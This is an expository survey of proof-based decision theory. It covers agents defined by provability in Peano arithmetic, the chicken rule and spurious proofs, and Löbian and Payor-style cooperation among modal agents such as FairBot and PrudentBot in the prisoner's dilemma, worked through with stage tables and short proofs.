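A formula can mention provability without anyone having to compute what is provable, so we can also write the agent as a sentence of arithmetic and ask whether it is true. Slepnev, in *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, gives a very small example, in which someone offers the agent chocolate. Let A be true if the agent says yes, and U be true if it gets chocolate. The diagonal lemma supplies sentences with

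- U ↔ A
- A ↔ □(A → U).

The first line makes A → U provable, so A is true and the agent gets its chocolate. Suppose instead that saying no brings the chocolate, so that U ↔ ¬A. If A were true, PA would prove A → ¬A, and hence ¬A. But A is the statement that something has a proof, and PA proves every true statement of this kind, so PA would also prove A. So if PA is consistent, A is false, and the agent says no and gets the chocolate. *From halting oracles to modal logic* shows how to derive such equivalences from the code of an agent with an oracle.

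These two sentences don't use the chicken rule. Nisan (2012), in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, wrote out a version that does. The agent A chooses between cooperating (C) and defecting (D) by the first of these lines that applies:

1. If PA proves A = C, then D.
2. If PA proves A = D, then C.
3. If PA proves a payoff for each action, and the one for C is higher, then C.
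4. Otherwise D.

With two actions, lines 1 and 2 are the chicken rule. Nisan at first said the function behind this definition was computable, but retracted the claim when a reader questioned it. If A were computable, PA could trace the computation and prove what A does, and the chicken rule would make A do something else. For the same reason, no ordinary program can behave like Slepnev's oracle agent.

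Writing the agent as a formula shows how much soundness we must assume. Nisan assumes only that PA + Con, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, is itself consistent. If PA proved A = C, it would also prove that line 1 applies and so that A = D, which is a contradiction. If PA proved A = D, it would also prove that line 2 gives C unless line 1 applies, and therefore that line 1 applies. PA would then prove its own inconsistency, which would make PA + Con inconsistent. So neither line ever applies. When C and D each have a fixed payoff, the agent cooperates exactly when the payoff for C is higher.

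The formula also cooperates with itself in the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation pays each player 1 and mutual defection 0. A lone defector gets 2 and the other player −1. The agent's formula takes the player's number as an input, so the two players are A₀ and A₁, and PA has to prove that they act alike. It can do so by cases:

- If PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, so line 1 makes both players defect.
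- If PA is consistent but PA + Con isn't, PA proves its own inconsistency. By the first case it proves that both players defect, so line 2 makes both cooperate.
- If PA + Con is consistent, lines 1 and 2 don't apply. Suppose A₀ cooperates. Then PA has proved a higher payoff for its C than for its D. C can pay only 1 or −1, and D only 2 or 0. If PA proved any other payoff for an action, it would prove that the player doesn't take that action, and we have excluded this. So the payoffs must be 1 and 0, which means PA has proved that A₁ does whatever A₀ does. PA then proves the same payoffs for A₁, which therefore cooperates too. The argument also works with the players swapped.

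So PA proves A₀ = A₁ without proving which case holds. Cooperating therefore yields 1 and defecting yields 0, so line 3 makes both players cooperate. Nisan's first proof used Löb's theorem, and Nisan found this one after Slepnev objected that the theorem shouldn't be necessary.

The result depends on the first two cases. Suppose two copies of Slepnev's oracle agent play each other, and differ only in that the first starts by looking for a proof that it doesn't defect, and the second for a proof that it doesn't cooperate. PA can't prove its own consistency, and if it were inconsistent, the first player would defect and the second would cooperate. So the only payoff PA could prove for the first player's defection is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. Likewise, the only payoff it could prove for the second player's cooperation is the payoff for cooperating against a defector, which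 is the lowest in the game, so the second player won't cooperate. The first player then can't have a proof that defecting earns the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, because it would act on that proof and the proof would be wrong. It finds no payoff for defecting and gives up.

### What happens to an agent without the rule

Benson-Tilsen argues that playing chicken is the only way to guarantee the best payoff. In his 2014 paper, the oracle agent has a list of payoffs for each action and keeps the first provable one. He proves that this agent is safe in all simple worlds only if every list starts with the highest possible payoff, or with a symbol ∞ that counts as higher than any payoff. With ∞ at the top, a proof that the agent won't take an action makes that action look infinitely good, which has much the same effect as the rule. If the lists start lower, the agent can choose badly.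 In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that tests 5 first for taking the 5, and 0 first for taking the 10, would still take the 5 if we raised the 10 to a million.

He later extended the argument to any agent that learns about its world only by asking the oracle whether PA proves "A() = a → U() = u". Assume that PA proves the true payoff of every action. For each action, the oracle then confirms either exactly one payoff or all of them, and it confirms all of them exactly when PA proves that the agent doesn't take the action. Take an agent with two actions, a and b:

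1. If the oracle confirms every payoff for both actions, the agent still has to do something. Say it takes a.
2. Suppose the agent also takes a when the oracle confirms one payoff for a and every payoff for b. It then doesn't follow the chicken rule for b.
3. PA can check lines 1 and 2 from the agent's code. So PA proves that if A() ≠ b is provable, the agent takes a.
4. That gives ⊢ □(A() ≠ b) → A() ≠ b, and by Löb's theorem ⊢ A() ≠ b.
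5. PA is sound, so the agent takes a.

This argument doesn't depend on the payoff of b. If a yields 5, the agent will take a whether b yields 10 or 10,000,000. To do well in all these worlds, the agent has to take b in the situation of line 2, as the chicken rule prescribes. With more actions, the argument applies to each in turn. The rule restricts what the agent does, so an agent can satisfy it without having a separate step for it in its code.

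Benson-Tilsen called the result "some small evidence" that an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs may have to cripple its knowledge of itself. His later argument requires the agent to halt whatever pattern of answers it receives, which he thought might be too restrictive. It also assumes that PA proves every payoff, which he called a strong assumption. That assumption generally fails when the world contains another agent with an oracle, because PA can't prove that this oracle doesn't answer yes to everything. He considered worlds with several agents the most interesting.

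### Objections to the rule

The rule makes the agent uncomputable. It also makes the agent deliberately prevent proofs about its own behaviour, which Benson-Tilsen finds unsatisfactory. He says it is unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own source code.

Nesov's opinion of the construction fell soon after Slepnev published it. Since S never proves A() ≠ a for any action a, adding A() = a to S as an axiom doesn't create a contradiction. Nesov first thought that this solved an old problem by giving a consistent theory of what would follow from each action. He then noticed an easier way to get such theories, which is to replace the agent inside the world with an equivalent program that S can't analyse. But the replacement requires finding every copy of the agent in the world, and anyone who can do that has already solved the problem. The theories are also peculiar.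 In Newcomb's problem, S proves that the agent will take both boxes only if the chicken rule makes it, so adding the axiom that it takes both boxes gives a theory in which S proves that it doesn't.

*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* argues that the rule can also miss a contradiction. Suppose an agent always pictures the number it is about to choose, and brain scans let us prove that it will picture a 5. We can also prove that if it chooses the 10, it pictures a 10 and nothing else. Choosing the 10 therefore implies a contradiction, from which any payoff follows. The post argues that the rule doesn't help, because the proofs are about the picture rather than the choice. This seems wrong for an agent with an oracle. The two facts together imply that the agent doesn't choose the 10, and the oracle recognises everything S proves, however indirect the proof, so the rule is triggered.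 The objection is stronger against an agent with a limited search, which could prove an absurd payoff within its limit and just miss the proof that triggers the rule. The post also calls the rule a hack, because it avoids one contradiction without defining what would have happened after another action. Nesov's second thoughts are similar.

### Agents without a separate rule

*Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* describes an agent that doesn't use the rule. It spends a fixed time searching for theorems of the form "A() = a → U() ≥ u", then takes the action with the highest u. If S is sound, that action yields at least u. With a long enough search, the agent therefore takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, for the same reason as Slepnev's 2010 agent.

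If we replace the time limit with an oracle and put no ceiling on payoffs, this agent fails. Suppose S proves that the agent gives up. Then S proves that the agent takes no action, so every lower bound is provable for every action. There is then no highest provable bound, so the agent gives up. S can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem S proves that the agent gives up, and therefore the agent gives up.

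A finite list of payoffs avoids this problem. For each action, the agent can collect every payoff that S proves and use the largest, as Slepnev's 2010 agent did. If S proved that the agent doesn't take a, S would also prove the best possible payoff for a. The agent would then take a, or another action for which S proves the same payoff, and would get that payoff because S is sound. So the agent either gets the best possible payoff or meets no spurious proofs. Slepnev and others used this approach in later versions written in provability logic, a modal logic for reasoning about □. In the discussion of *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, one contributor remarked that the chicken rule was gone and he couldn't remember why they had needed it. Someone pointed out in reply that the 2011 agent looked for only one payoff per action. Another contributor observed that the new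 agent still contains a sort of chicken rule, because it favors any action that it can prove it won't take.

Some authors still want an explicit rule for agents that reason with probabilities. In evidential decision theory, the value of an action is the expected payoff given that the agent takes it. The probability of payoff u given action a is P(U() = u and A() = a) divided by P(A() = a). If the agent has proved that it won't take a, both numbers are 0 and the result is undefined. The agent can't use the largest provable payoff instead, because it compares expected payoffs and one of them is undefined. A contributor to the same discussion argued that the chicken rule would keep these conditional probabilities well defined.

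Benson-Tilsen had doubts about carrying the rule over. The most direct version makes the agent take any action it assigns probability 0. He warned that in a framework Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2013 for assigning probabilities to logical statements, this may only raise the probability from 0 to an infinitesimal, a quantity above 0 but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. The agent could then divide by the probability, but it would be valuing the action by what happens in cases it regards as almost impossible.

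## Working out what programs do when they reason about each other

Nisan's formula cooperates with its copy because PA can prove that the two players act alike. Two people who write their programs separately can't count on such a proof, so each program has to work out what the other will do. The usual model problem for this is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which each program receives the other's source code before it moves. As before, each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

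The usual argument for defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma assumes that the other player's move is fixed. This assumption can fail when the players are programs that can read each other's code, because a different program may get a different response. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare the game to Newcomb's problem, in which only one side predicts the other. In this game, each program both chooses and predicts. The game has only two moves, so it is small enough to analyse completely. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) lists interactions between AI agents, smart contracts and transparent institutions among the things such games might model.

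In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport argued that two players who know each other to be rational should cooperate, since whatever reasoning persuades one will persuade the other. Douglas Hofstadter later called this superrationality. It is controversial because it assumes that the players reason alike, but programs that can read each other's code can check whether they do. J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates exactly when its opponent's code is the same as its own. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot.

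Moshe Tennenholtz arrived at the same program in 2004 and described it in terms of game theory. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If one submits any other program instead, the other player's CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which people choose programs. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. He also proved that any feasible payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium, provided each player gets at least what it could secure by itself. Game theorists call this type of result a folk theorem.

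CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so two CliqueBots that differ by a space, or that use different number codes for text, defect against each other. Critch (2016), who later studied programs with a proof budget, calls this test for equality fragile. A designer could add a list of approved programs, but would have to reason about each of them in advance. Running the opponent to see what it does also fails if the opponent does the same, because neither run ever ends. Some later programs avoid this by occasionally acting without a simulation.

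### FairBot

FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. If PA is sound, FairBot is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. To do so, it would need PA to prove a falsehood.

The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots play each other. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft that they cooperate. The proof also works for two FairBots written in different programming languages. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first".

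1. ⊢ □B → A and ⊢ □A → B, from the code of the two programs.
2. ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of both statements gives a proof of each.
3. ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. ⊢ A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

The two outcomes aren't symmetrical because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate and defects by default. If each program instead defected exactly when it could prove that the other defects, the same four lines would show that both defect.

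Two FairBots also form a program equilibrium. Each gets 2, and a player can get the only higher payoff, 3, only by exploiting its opponent. Unlike two CliqueBots, they don't have to be copies of each other. LaVictoire and colleagues (2014) emphasise that their agents cooperate at equilibrium without the prior coordination that earlier constructions required.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, although it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a real fault and warn against thinking of CooperateBot as a trusting person. Their example is someone with a cold deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate into a form that would put its host in hospital, with a small chance of causing a full outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet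 nobody would feel obliged to cooperate in return by going out and infecting their friends.

### The logic of provability

Finding a new argument from Löb's theorem for every pair of programs would be laborious, but provability logic, or GL (for Gödel and Löb), reduces the work to a calculation. Its formulas contain variables that stand for sentences, the constants ⊤ (true) and ⊥ (false), the usual logical connectives, and □, but no numbers or code.

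GL has the ordinary laws of logic and two further axioms: □(p → q) → (□p → □q), which is P2, and □(□p → p) → □p, which is Löb's theorem as PA proves it about itself. It also has a rule corresponding to P1, which makes □p a theorem whenever p is. *Incompleteness and provability logic* (2017) explains that Robert Solovay proved these principles complete in 1976, meaning that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every arithmetical sentence we can get by replacing its variables with sentences. *A primer on provability logic* adds that a program can decide whether GL proves a given formula. The worst cases are very hard, but the formulas in these games are usually short.

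Write X(Z) for the sentence "X cooperates with Z". Barasz and colleagues define a modal agent X by a formula φ and a fixed list of simpler modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ such that, for every opponent Z, PA proves

X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ)).

Every variable in φ has to lie inside a □, so X responds only to what is provable about Z. Agents of rank 0 use only Z(X), the opponent's treatment of X itself. An agent of higher rank can also use the opponent's treatment of agents of lower rank. This prevents an endless chain of definitions. Four examples are:

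- CooperateBot(Z) ↔ ⊤
- DefectBot(Z) ↔ ⊥
- FairBot(Z) ↔ □Z(FairBot)
- PrudentBot(Z) ↔ □Z(PrudentBot) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬Z(DefectBot))

FairBot cooperates even with CooperateBot, and Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to correct this. PrudentBot cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and if PA plus the assumption that PA is consistent proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates with every opponent.

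### Why each match has one answer

When two modal agents play each other, each agent's formula refers to the other, giving a pair of equations such as a ↔ □b and b ↔ □a. Circular equations can have several solutions or none. If each player simply copied the other's move, we would have a ↔ b, which holds whether both cooperate or both defect. If one copied and the other did the opposite, there would be no solution. An earlier proposal by Wiebe van der Hoek and colleagues, in which strategies depend directly on each other's moves, has both problems.

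Having the variables inside □ prevents this. The fixed-point theorem, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved, states that if every p in φ(p) lies inside a □, then GL proves H ↔ φ(H) for some formula H without p. For example, p ↔ ¬□p has the solution ¬□⊥, and p ↔ □p has the solution ⊤. The proof also shows how to construct H.

Löb's theorem also shows that the solution is unique up to provable equivalence. Suppose PA proves both p ↔ φ(p) and q ↔ φ(q). If p ↔ q is provable, p and q are interchangeable inside every □, so φ(p) and φ(q) are equivalent, and so are p and q. PA can carry out this argument, so ⊢ □(p ↔ q) → (p ↔ q). By Löb's theorem, ⊢ p ↔ q.

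Two modal agents' formulas therefore determine how they act toward each other, whatever else is in their code. Barasz and colleagues also prove that a modal agent treats two opponents alike if PA proves that those opponents always make the same moves. CliqueBot isn't a modal agent, because it cooperates with an exact copy of itself but defects against a reworded version that behaves the same way.

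### Calculating a match in stages

You can find the answer by writing out the equations and filling in a table one row at a time, with one row for each stage, numbered from 0.

1. At stage 0, every statement that begins with □ is true.
2. At each later stage, □φ is true if φ was true at all earlier stages, and false otherwise.
3. Once the □ statements have values, work out the moves at that stage by ordinary logic.
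4. Stop when two successive rows give every □ statement the same value. The last row shows what the programs do.

The table always settles. A □ statement starts out true, and once it becomes false it stays false. If no □ statement changes from one row to the next, the moves don't change either, so nothing can change after that. With k different □ statements, the table therefore settles by stage k.

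Two FairBots give the shortest table. The equations are a ↔ □b and b ↔ □a.

| Stage | □a | □b | First FairBot | Second FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | C | C |
| 1 | true | true | C | C |

At stage 0 both □ statements are true, so both programs cooperate. At stage 1 the statements are true again because both programs cooperated at stage 0, and the table stays the same from then on. Without the table, showing that both programs cooperate took an argument from Löb's theorem.

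Against DefectBot, the equations are a ↔ □b and b ↔ ⊥.

| Stage | □b | FairBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | C | D |
| 1 | false | D | D |
| 2 | false | D | D |

FairBot defects, as we would expect, but the C at stage 0 needs explaining, since FairBot never really cooperates with DefectBot.

### What the stages mean

The stages are cases that PA can't rule out. Stage 0 is the case in which PA is inconsistent. Every sentence then has a proof, so every □ statement is true. Stage 1 is the case in which PA is consistent but proves that it isn't. Nisan's proof about cooperation used these same two cases. Write □ⁿ⊥ for ⊥ with n boxes in front. Stage n is the case in which □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ is true and □ⁿ⊥ is false. (Logicians would call the stages the possible worlds of a Kripke frame, a structure for interpreting modal formulas.)

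PA can prove that in case n, every sentence in the table has the value in row n. Only rule 2 needs an argument. Suppose the rows before n are correct.

- If φ is true in all of them, PA proves □ⁿ⊥ → φ. By P1 and P2 it also proves □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ → □φ, so □φ is true in case n.
- If φ is false in an earlier row m, a proof of φ would also refute case m, so PA would prove □ᵐ⁺¹⊥ → □ᵐ⊥. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove □ᵐ⊥. That makes □ᵐ⁺¹⊥ true and therefore □ⁿ⊥ true as well, which case n excludes. So □φ is false in case n.

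If PA is sound, □ⁿ⊥ is false for every n, so none of these cases holds and the programs' actual moves are those in the rows after the table settles. The earlier rows show what different formal systems can prove. Let PA+1 be PA with the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 be PA+1 with the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. PA proves a sentence about a match exactly when it is true at every stage, and PA+n proves it exactly when it is true from stage n onward.

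This explains the C in FairBot's match with DefectBot. FairBot defects because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA can't prove that FairBot defects, because it would then prove its own consistency. PA+1 can prove it, and FairBot defects from stage 1 on.

### PrudentBot's matches

When PrudentBot meets FairBot, PrudentBot's second test depends on how FairBot treats DefectBot, and we already have the table for that match. Let p be "PrudentBot cooperates", f be "FairBot cooperates", and s be "¬□⊥ → FairBot defects against DefectBot". The equations are p ↔ □f ∧ □s and f ↔ □p.

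| Stage | □⊥ | FairBot against DefectBot | s | □s | □f | □p | PrudentBot | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | C | true | true | true | true | C | C |
| 1 | false | D | true | true | true | true | C | C |
| 2 | false | D | true | true | true | true | C | C |

At stage 0, FairBot cooperates with DefectBot, but s is true because its premise ¬□⊥ is false. From stage 1 on, the premise is true and FairBot defects against DefectBot. So s is true and both programs cooperate at every stage.

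Against CooperateBot, s becomes "¬□⊥ → CooperateBot defects against DefectBot". CooperateBot never defects, so s is true only when □⊥ is true. Let c be "CooperateBot cooperates".

| Stage | □⊥ | s | □s | □c | PrudentBot | CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | true | C | C |
| 1 | false | false | true | true | C | C |
| 2 | false | false | false | true | D | C |
| 3 | false | false | false | true | D | C |

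PrudentBot defects and gets 3. It starts defecting only at stage 2 because s first becomes false at stage 1, and □s becomes false one stage later. Proving this result therefore requires PA+2.

PrudentBot also cooperates with itself. It plays C against DefectBot at stage 0 and D afterwards, as FairBot does, so s is again true at every stage, and the equation p ↔ □p ∧ □s gives cooperation at every stage.

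### Why PrudentBot needs the assumption that PA is consistent

Without the premise ¬□⊥ in the second test, PrudentBot would need a proof in PA itself that its opponent defects against DefectBot. FairBot would fail this test because PA can't prove that it does. The weakened PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot at stage 0 and defects from stage 1 on. FairBot's cooperation depends on □p, so it cooperates at stage 1 but defects from stage 2 on. Both therefore end up defecting and get a payoff of 1. The weakened PrudentBot defects against itself for the same reason that it defects against FairBot.

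The premise solves this problem for programs that search for proofs in PA, but not for all sensible opponents. One exception is a FairBot that differs from the usual one only in searching for proofs in PA+1, a slightly stronger system. Against DefectBot, it cooperates at stages 0 and 1 and defects from stage 2 on. At stage 1, PA is consistent and this FairBot still cooperates with DefectBot, so s is false. PrudentBot therefore defects from stage 2 on, the FairBot starts defecting at stage 3, and each gets 1.

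Barasz and colleagues note that PrudentBot can use a much stronger PA+n for its second test without losing any safety. Replacing ¬□⊥ with ¬□□⊥, so that the test uses PA+2, restores cooperation with the PA+1 FairBot. PrudentBot still defects against CooperateBot, but one stage later. The change lets PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents, but the limit remains for stronger ones.

### How safe and how robust these programs are

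PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot. It cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and if PA is sound, everything it proves is true. This argument applies to every opponent, including programs that aren't modal agents. A pair of PrudentBots is therefore also a program equilibrium.

Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. They can also search for proofs in different formal systems and still cooperate, provided the systems share a core in which Löb's theorem holds and which can prove that both systems include it. The systems can even contradict each other, as in Barasz and colleagues' example of one FairBot that uses PA+1 and another that uses PA with the false axiom □⊥.

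Cooperation in that example doesn't make both programs safe. The FairBot with the false axiom would also cooperate with an agent whose formula is □⊥, because its system proves that this agent cooperates. PA is consistent, so the agent actually defects and gets a payoff of 3. The shared core is enough for robust cooperation, but a program is safe only if its own system is sound.

*Comparing Payor and Löb* (2025) instead describes cooperation through Löb's theorem as very fragile, since the choice between PA and PA+1 can decide whether two agents cooperate, even though someone who trusts PA would normally trust PA+1 too. Cooperation is robust for FairBot, which checks only whether its opponent cooperates with it, because the shared core is enough for that. PrudentBot's cooperation is fragile because it also has to prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and that proof needs a system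 strong enough to rule out the opponent finding a proof that DefectBot cooperates.

We might hope to avoid the trouble by getting rid of the test that involves DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that something like it is necessary. If an agent X of rank 0 provably cooperates with FairBot, it also cooperates with CooperateBot:

1. X has rank 0, so X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X)) for some formula φ.
2. CooperateBot always cooperates, so X(CooperateBot) ↔ φ(⊤).
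3. FairBot cooperates when X provably does, so X(FairBot) ↔ φ(□X(FairBot)).
4. PA proves X(FairBot) by assumption, so by P1 it proves □X(FairBot). That makes □X(FairBot) provably equivalent to ⊤.
5. Lines 2 to 4 give X(CooperateBot) ↔ X(FairBot), so X cooperates with CooperateBot.

X has to check how an opponent treats another program to tell whether it provably responds to X's cooperation or cooperates regardless, because the two kinds of opponent look the same from X's position.

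### Why there is no best modal agent

PrudentBot does better than FairBot against CooperateBot and just as well against FairBot and DefectBot. But no program can be best if every program is allowed as an opponent, because for any program X, someone can write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program.

Restricting opponents to modal agents excludes those that react to details of the code, but the difficulty remains. If two modal agents act differently against some modal agent, then there is a modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Barasz and colleagues illustrate this with TrollBot, defined by TrollBot(Z) ↔ □Z(DefectBot). It cooperates with exactly those programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, even though cooperating with DefectBot is usually a mistake. CooperateBot gets 2 against TrollBot. PrudentBot defects against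 DefectBot, so TrollBot defects against it, and PrudentBot gets only 1.

Testing agents only against modal opponents can also hide a weakness. JustBot cooperates with Z exactly when PA proves that Z cooperates with FairBot. FairBot does the same, so the two agents make the same move against every opponent, and no modal agent can treat them differently. But a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of FairBot's code will exploit JustBot, while FairBot is safe against it.

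The third obstacle is a family of programs that are slow to start cooperating. For each number K,

WaitFairBot_K(Z) ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → Z(WaitFairBot_K)).

The first half is false at stages 0 to K, so WaitFairBot_K defects there against everyone. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K once K is large enough. Barasz and colleagues left out their proof because it had become too long, but the stages give a short one:

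1. Suppose X defects against DefectBot. Then its table against DefectBot settles on D at some stage n.
2. Choose K at least as large as n. Through stage K, WaitFairBot_K defects against everyone, exactly as DefectBot does.
3. X's move at each stage depends only on earlier stages. So at stage K, X does what it would do against DefectBot, and defects.
4. At stage K, ¬□ᴷ⊥ is true and X doesn't cooperate. The statement inside the second □ is therefore false there, and the □ is false at every later stage.
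5. So WaitFairBot_K defects against X at all stages.

Searching for proofs in a stronger system lets FairBot cooperate with more versions of WaitFairBot, but not with all of them. A FairBot that searches in PA+2 achieves mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot₁, while one that searches in PA doesn't. But the PA+2 version settles on defecting against DefectBot at stage 3, so it fails to achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot₃.

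Barasz and colleagues don't think these results rule out every useful standard of optimality. They think PrudentBot may be good enough against the opponents one would expect to meet, since nobody would have much reason to write TrollBot or JustBot. However, they don't know how to make "expect to meet" precise. I find that defence weaker against WaitFairBot. The WaitFairBot family is artificial, but the PA+1 FairBot is not, and it defeats the original PrudentBot.

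In matching pennies, a game of pure conflict, one player wins if the two moves match and the other wins if they differ. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* proves that whatever probability distribution over modal agents one player uses, the other has a reply that wins almost every time. The game with modal agents therefore has no Nash equilibrium, whereas ordinary matching pennies has one in which both players toss a fair coin.

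### Payor's lemma

The proofs of cooperation so far depend on Löb's theorem, whose proof uses the self-referential sentence ψ. James Payor found a shorter way, using a lemma which states that if ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2023) uses Payor's lemma to prove cooperation in groups.

1. ⊢ x → (□x → x), by logic alone.
2. ⊢ □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by P1 and P2.
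3. ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, the hypothesis.
4. ⊢ □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ □(□x → x), from line 4 by P1.
6. ⊢ x, from lines 3 and 5.

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023) reads x as "everyone in the group cooperates". The group is trustworthy if □x → x holds, meaning that it will cooperate if there is a proof that it will. The hypothesis is then that everyone cooperates if the group is provably trustworthy. By line 2, a group that provably cooperates is provably trustworthy, so by the hypothesis it cooperates. This means that the group is trustworthy. Since PA has now proved that the group is trustworthy, everyone cooperates.

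For three agents, let E be "A, B and C all cooperate". Each agent may search for proofs in its own extension of PA, and □E means that all three systems prove E. Suppose each agent cooperates if its own system proves □E → E. If all three systems prove □E → E, all three agents cooperate, so □(□E → E) → E. This is the hypothesis of the lemma with x = E, so PA proves that everyone cooperates. Critch's argument takes about six lines, compared with about eighteen for an argument that first proves Löb's theorem.

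The proof of the lemma uses neither ψ nor P3. The self-reference is instead in the agents' rules, each of which refers to what the whole group will do. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) points out that the proof works in K, the weakest of the standard modal logics, which has only counterparts of P1 and P2.

For two players, the corresponding agent cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate if the agent provably cooperates. With A for "the agent cooperates" and B for "the opponent cooperates", the rule is A ↔ □(□A → B). Payor described the idea as looking at what the opponent is thinking while assuming that whenever the opponent checks on the agent, it finds that the agent cooperates. This assumption breaks the loop in which each program reasons about the other's reasoning.

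In the discussion below Critch's post, a contributor proved that this agent is unexploitable:

1. ⊢ A → □A. A is equivalent to a statement that begins with □, so this follows from P3.
2. ⊢ A → □□A, from line 1 and P3.
3. ⊢ A → (□□A → □B), from the agent's rule by P2.
4. ⊢ A → □B, from lines 2 and 3.

So if the agent cooperates, PA proves that its opponent does too, and if PA is sound, the opponent does cooperate. The converse also holds, because a proof of B gives a proof of □A → B. PA therefore proves A ↔ □B, which is FairBot's rule. With unlimited proofs in PA, the new agent behaves the same way as FairBot, including cooperating with CooperateBot, so the lemma gives us a different proof of the cooperation but not a better player.

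The rule still depends on an ordinary "if … then" statement, □A → B, which is true whenever □A is false, though the rule may look closer to sensible decision-making because the agent considers what its own cooperation would lead to. If the agent could prove that no proof of its cooperation exists, it would cooperate even with DefectBot. It can't prove this, because PA would again be proving its own consistency. The false premises that produced spurious proofs are still there, and they do no harm only because of what PA can't prove. One participant in the discussion suspected that the construction works because two oddities cancel out.

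The □ in front of A matters too. Payor's follow-up, *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023), starts with an agent that looks for a proof of plain A → B, facing an opponent that cooperates if it can prove A. They cooperate, but only because PA can prove that the first agent never cooperates without a proof, so A implies □A and hence B. If the agent looks for a proof of □A → B instead, the proof follows immediately from the opponent's rule. The post also gives a version for larger groups, with simpler logic, in which every agent relies on one shared checking process. Payor warns that the group can be manipulated if that process is unreliable.

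Payor had hoped to cover cases that Löb's theorem doesn't. After writing out the constructions, he noticed that the same method also proves Löb's theorem, and he was no longer sure how different his lemma was from the theorem. The two are very close in PA. *Comparing Payor and Löb* notes that □x and □(□x → x) are provably equivalent there, so a rule that responds to one also responds to the other. That equivalence depends on Löb's theorem, which fails in theories that assign probabilities to statements about their own probabilities. Payor's lemma requires less of □, so a version of it might still hold in those theories.

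## Proving that a decision procedure is optimal, and testing the claim

Each result about PrudentBot covers a single match, and no modal agent is best against all the others. A general claim is easier to prove for problems in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does. In November 2014 Benja Fallenstein proved that a version of UDT gets the best possible payoff in a class of such problems. That month Fallenstein also formalized an argument that every decision procedure fails on some problem of this kind. The two results are compatible because the optimality theorem lets the agent's axioms depend on the problem.

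### Which problems count as fair

A modal decision problem has m possible actions and n possible outcomes, ranked from best to worst. It consists of formulas P₁, …, Pₙ in the variables a₁, …, aₘ, where aᵢ stands for "the agent takes action i" and Pⱼ for "outcome j results". GL must prove that exactly one outcome results. A modal decision procedure consists of formulas T₁, …, Tₘ that give the action in terms of variables u₁, …, uₙ for the outcomes, and GL must prove that the agent takes exactly one action.

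The world may run the agent, so the aᵢ can occur anywhere in the first set of formulas. The agent can't run the world without starting an endless loop, so every uⱼ in the agent's formulas must be inside a □. By the fixed-point theorem, the combined equations have exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence. Every procedure therefore takes a definite action and gets a definite outcome in every problem.

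Slepnev had already set aside worlds that penalise an agent for its code. *Problematic Problems for TDT*, which drnickbone posted on LessWrong in 2012, gives a blatant example. TDT is timeless decision theory, a relative of UDT that Yudkowsky proposed. The problem offers the two boxes from Newcomb's problem, but the opaque box is empty if the agent runs TDT and otherwise holds 1,000,000. A TDT agent can't get more than 1,000 whatever it chooses, so its low payoff isn't evidence that it chose badly.

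To exclude such cases, Fallenstein requires a problem to be provably extensional. Writing a ↔ b for "agents a and b take the same action" and P(a) ↔ P(b) for "they get the same outcome", the condition is

GL ⊢ (a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)).

If no aᵢ lies inside a □, this is a law of ordinary logic. Slepnev's program for Newcomb's problem meets this condition, because it only runs A() and uses its output.

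A world whose outcome depends on what PA can prove about the agent usually fails the condition. Suppose the good outcome results exactly when PA proves that the agent takes action 1. One agent always takes action 1, and another takes it exactly when PA is consistent. Both in fact take action 1, but PA can prove this only about the first, so only the first gets the good outcome.

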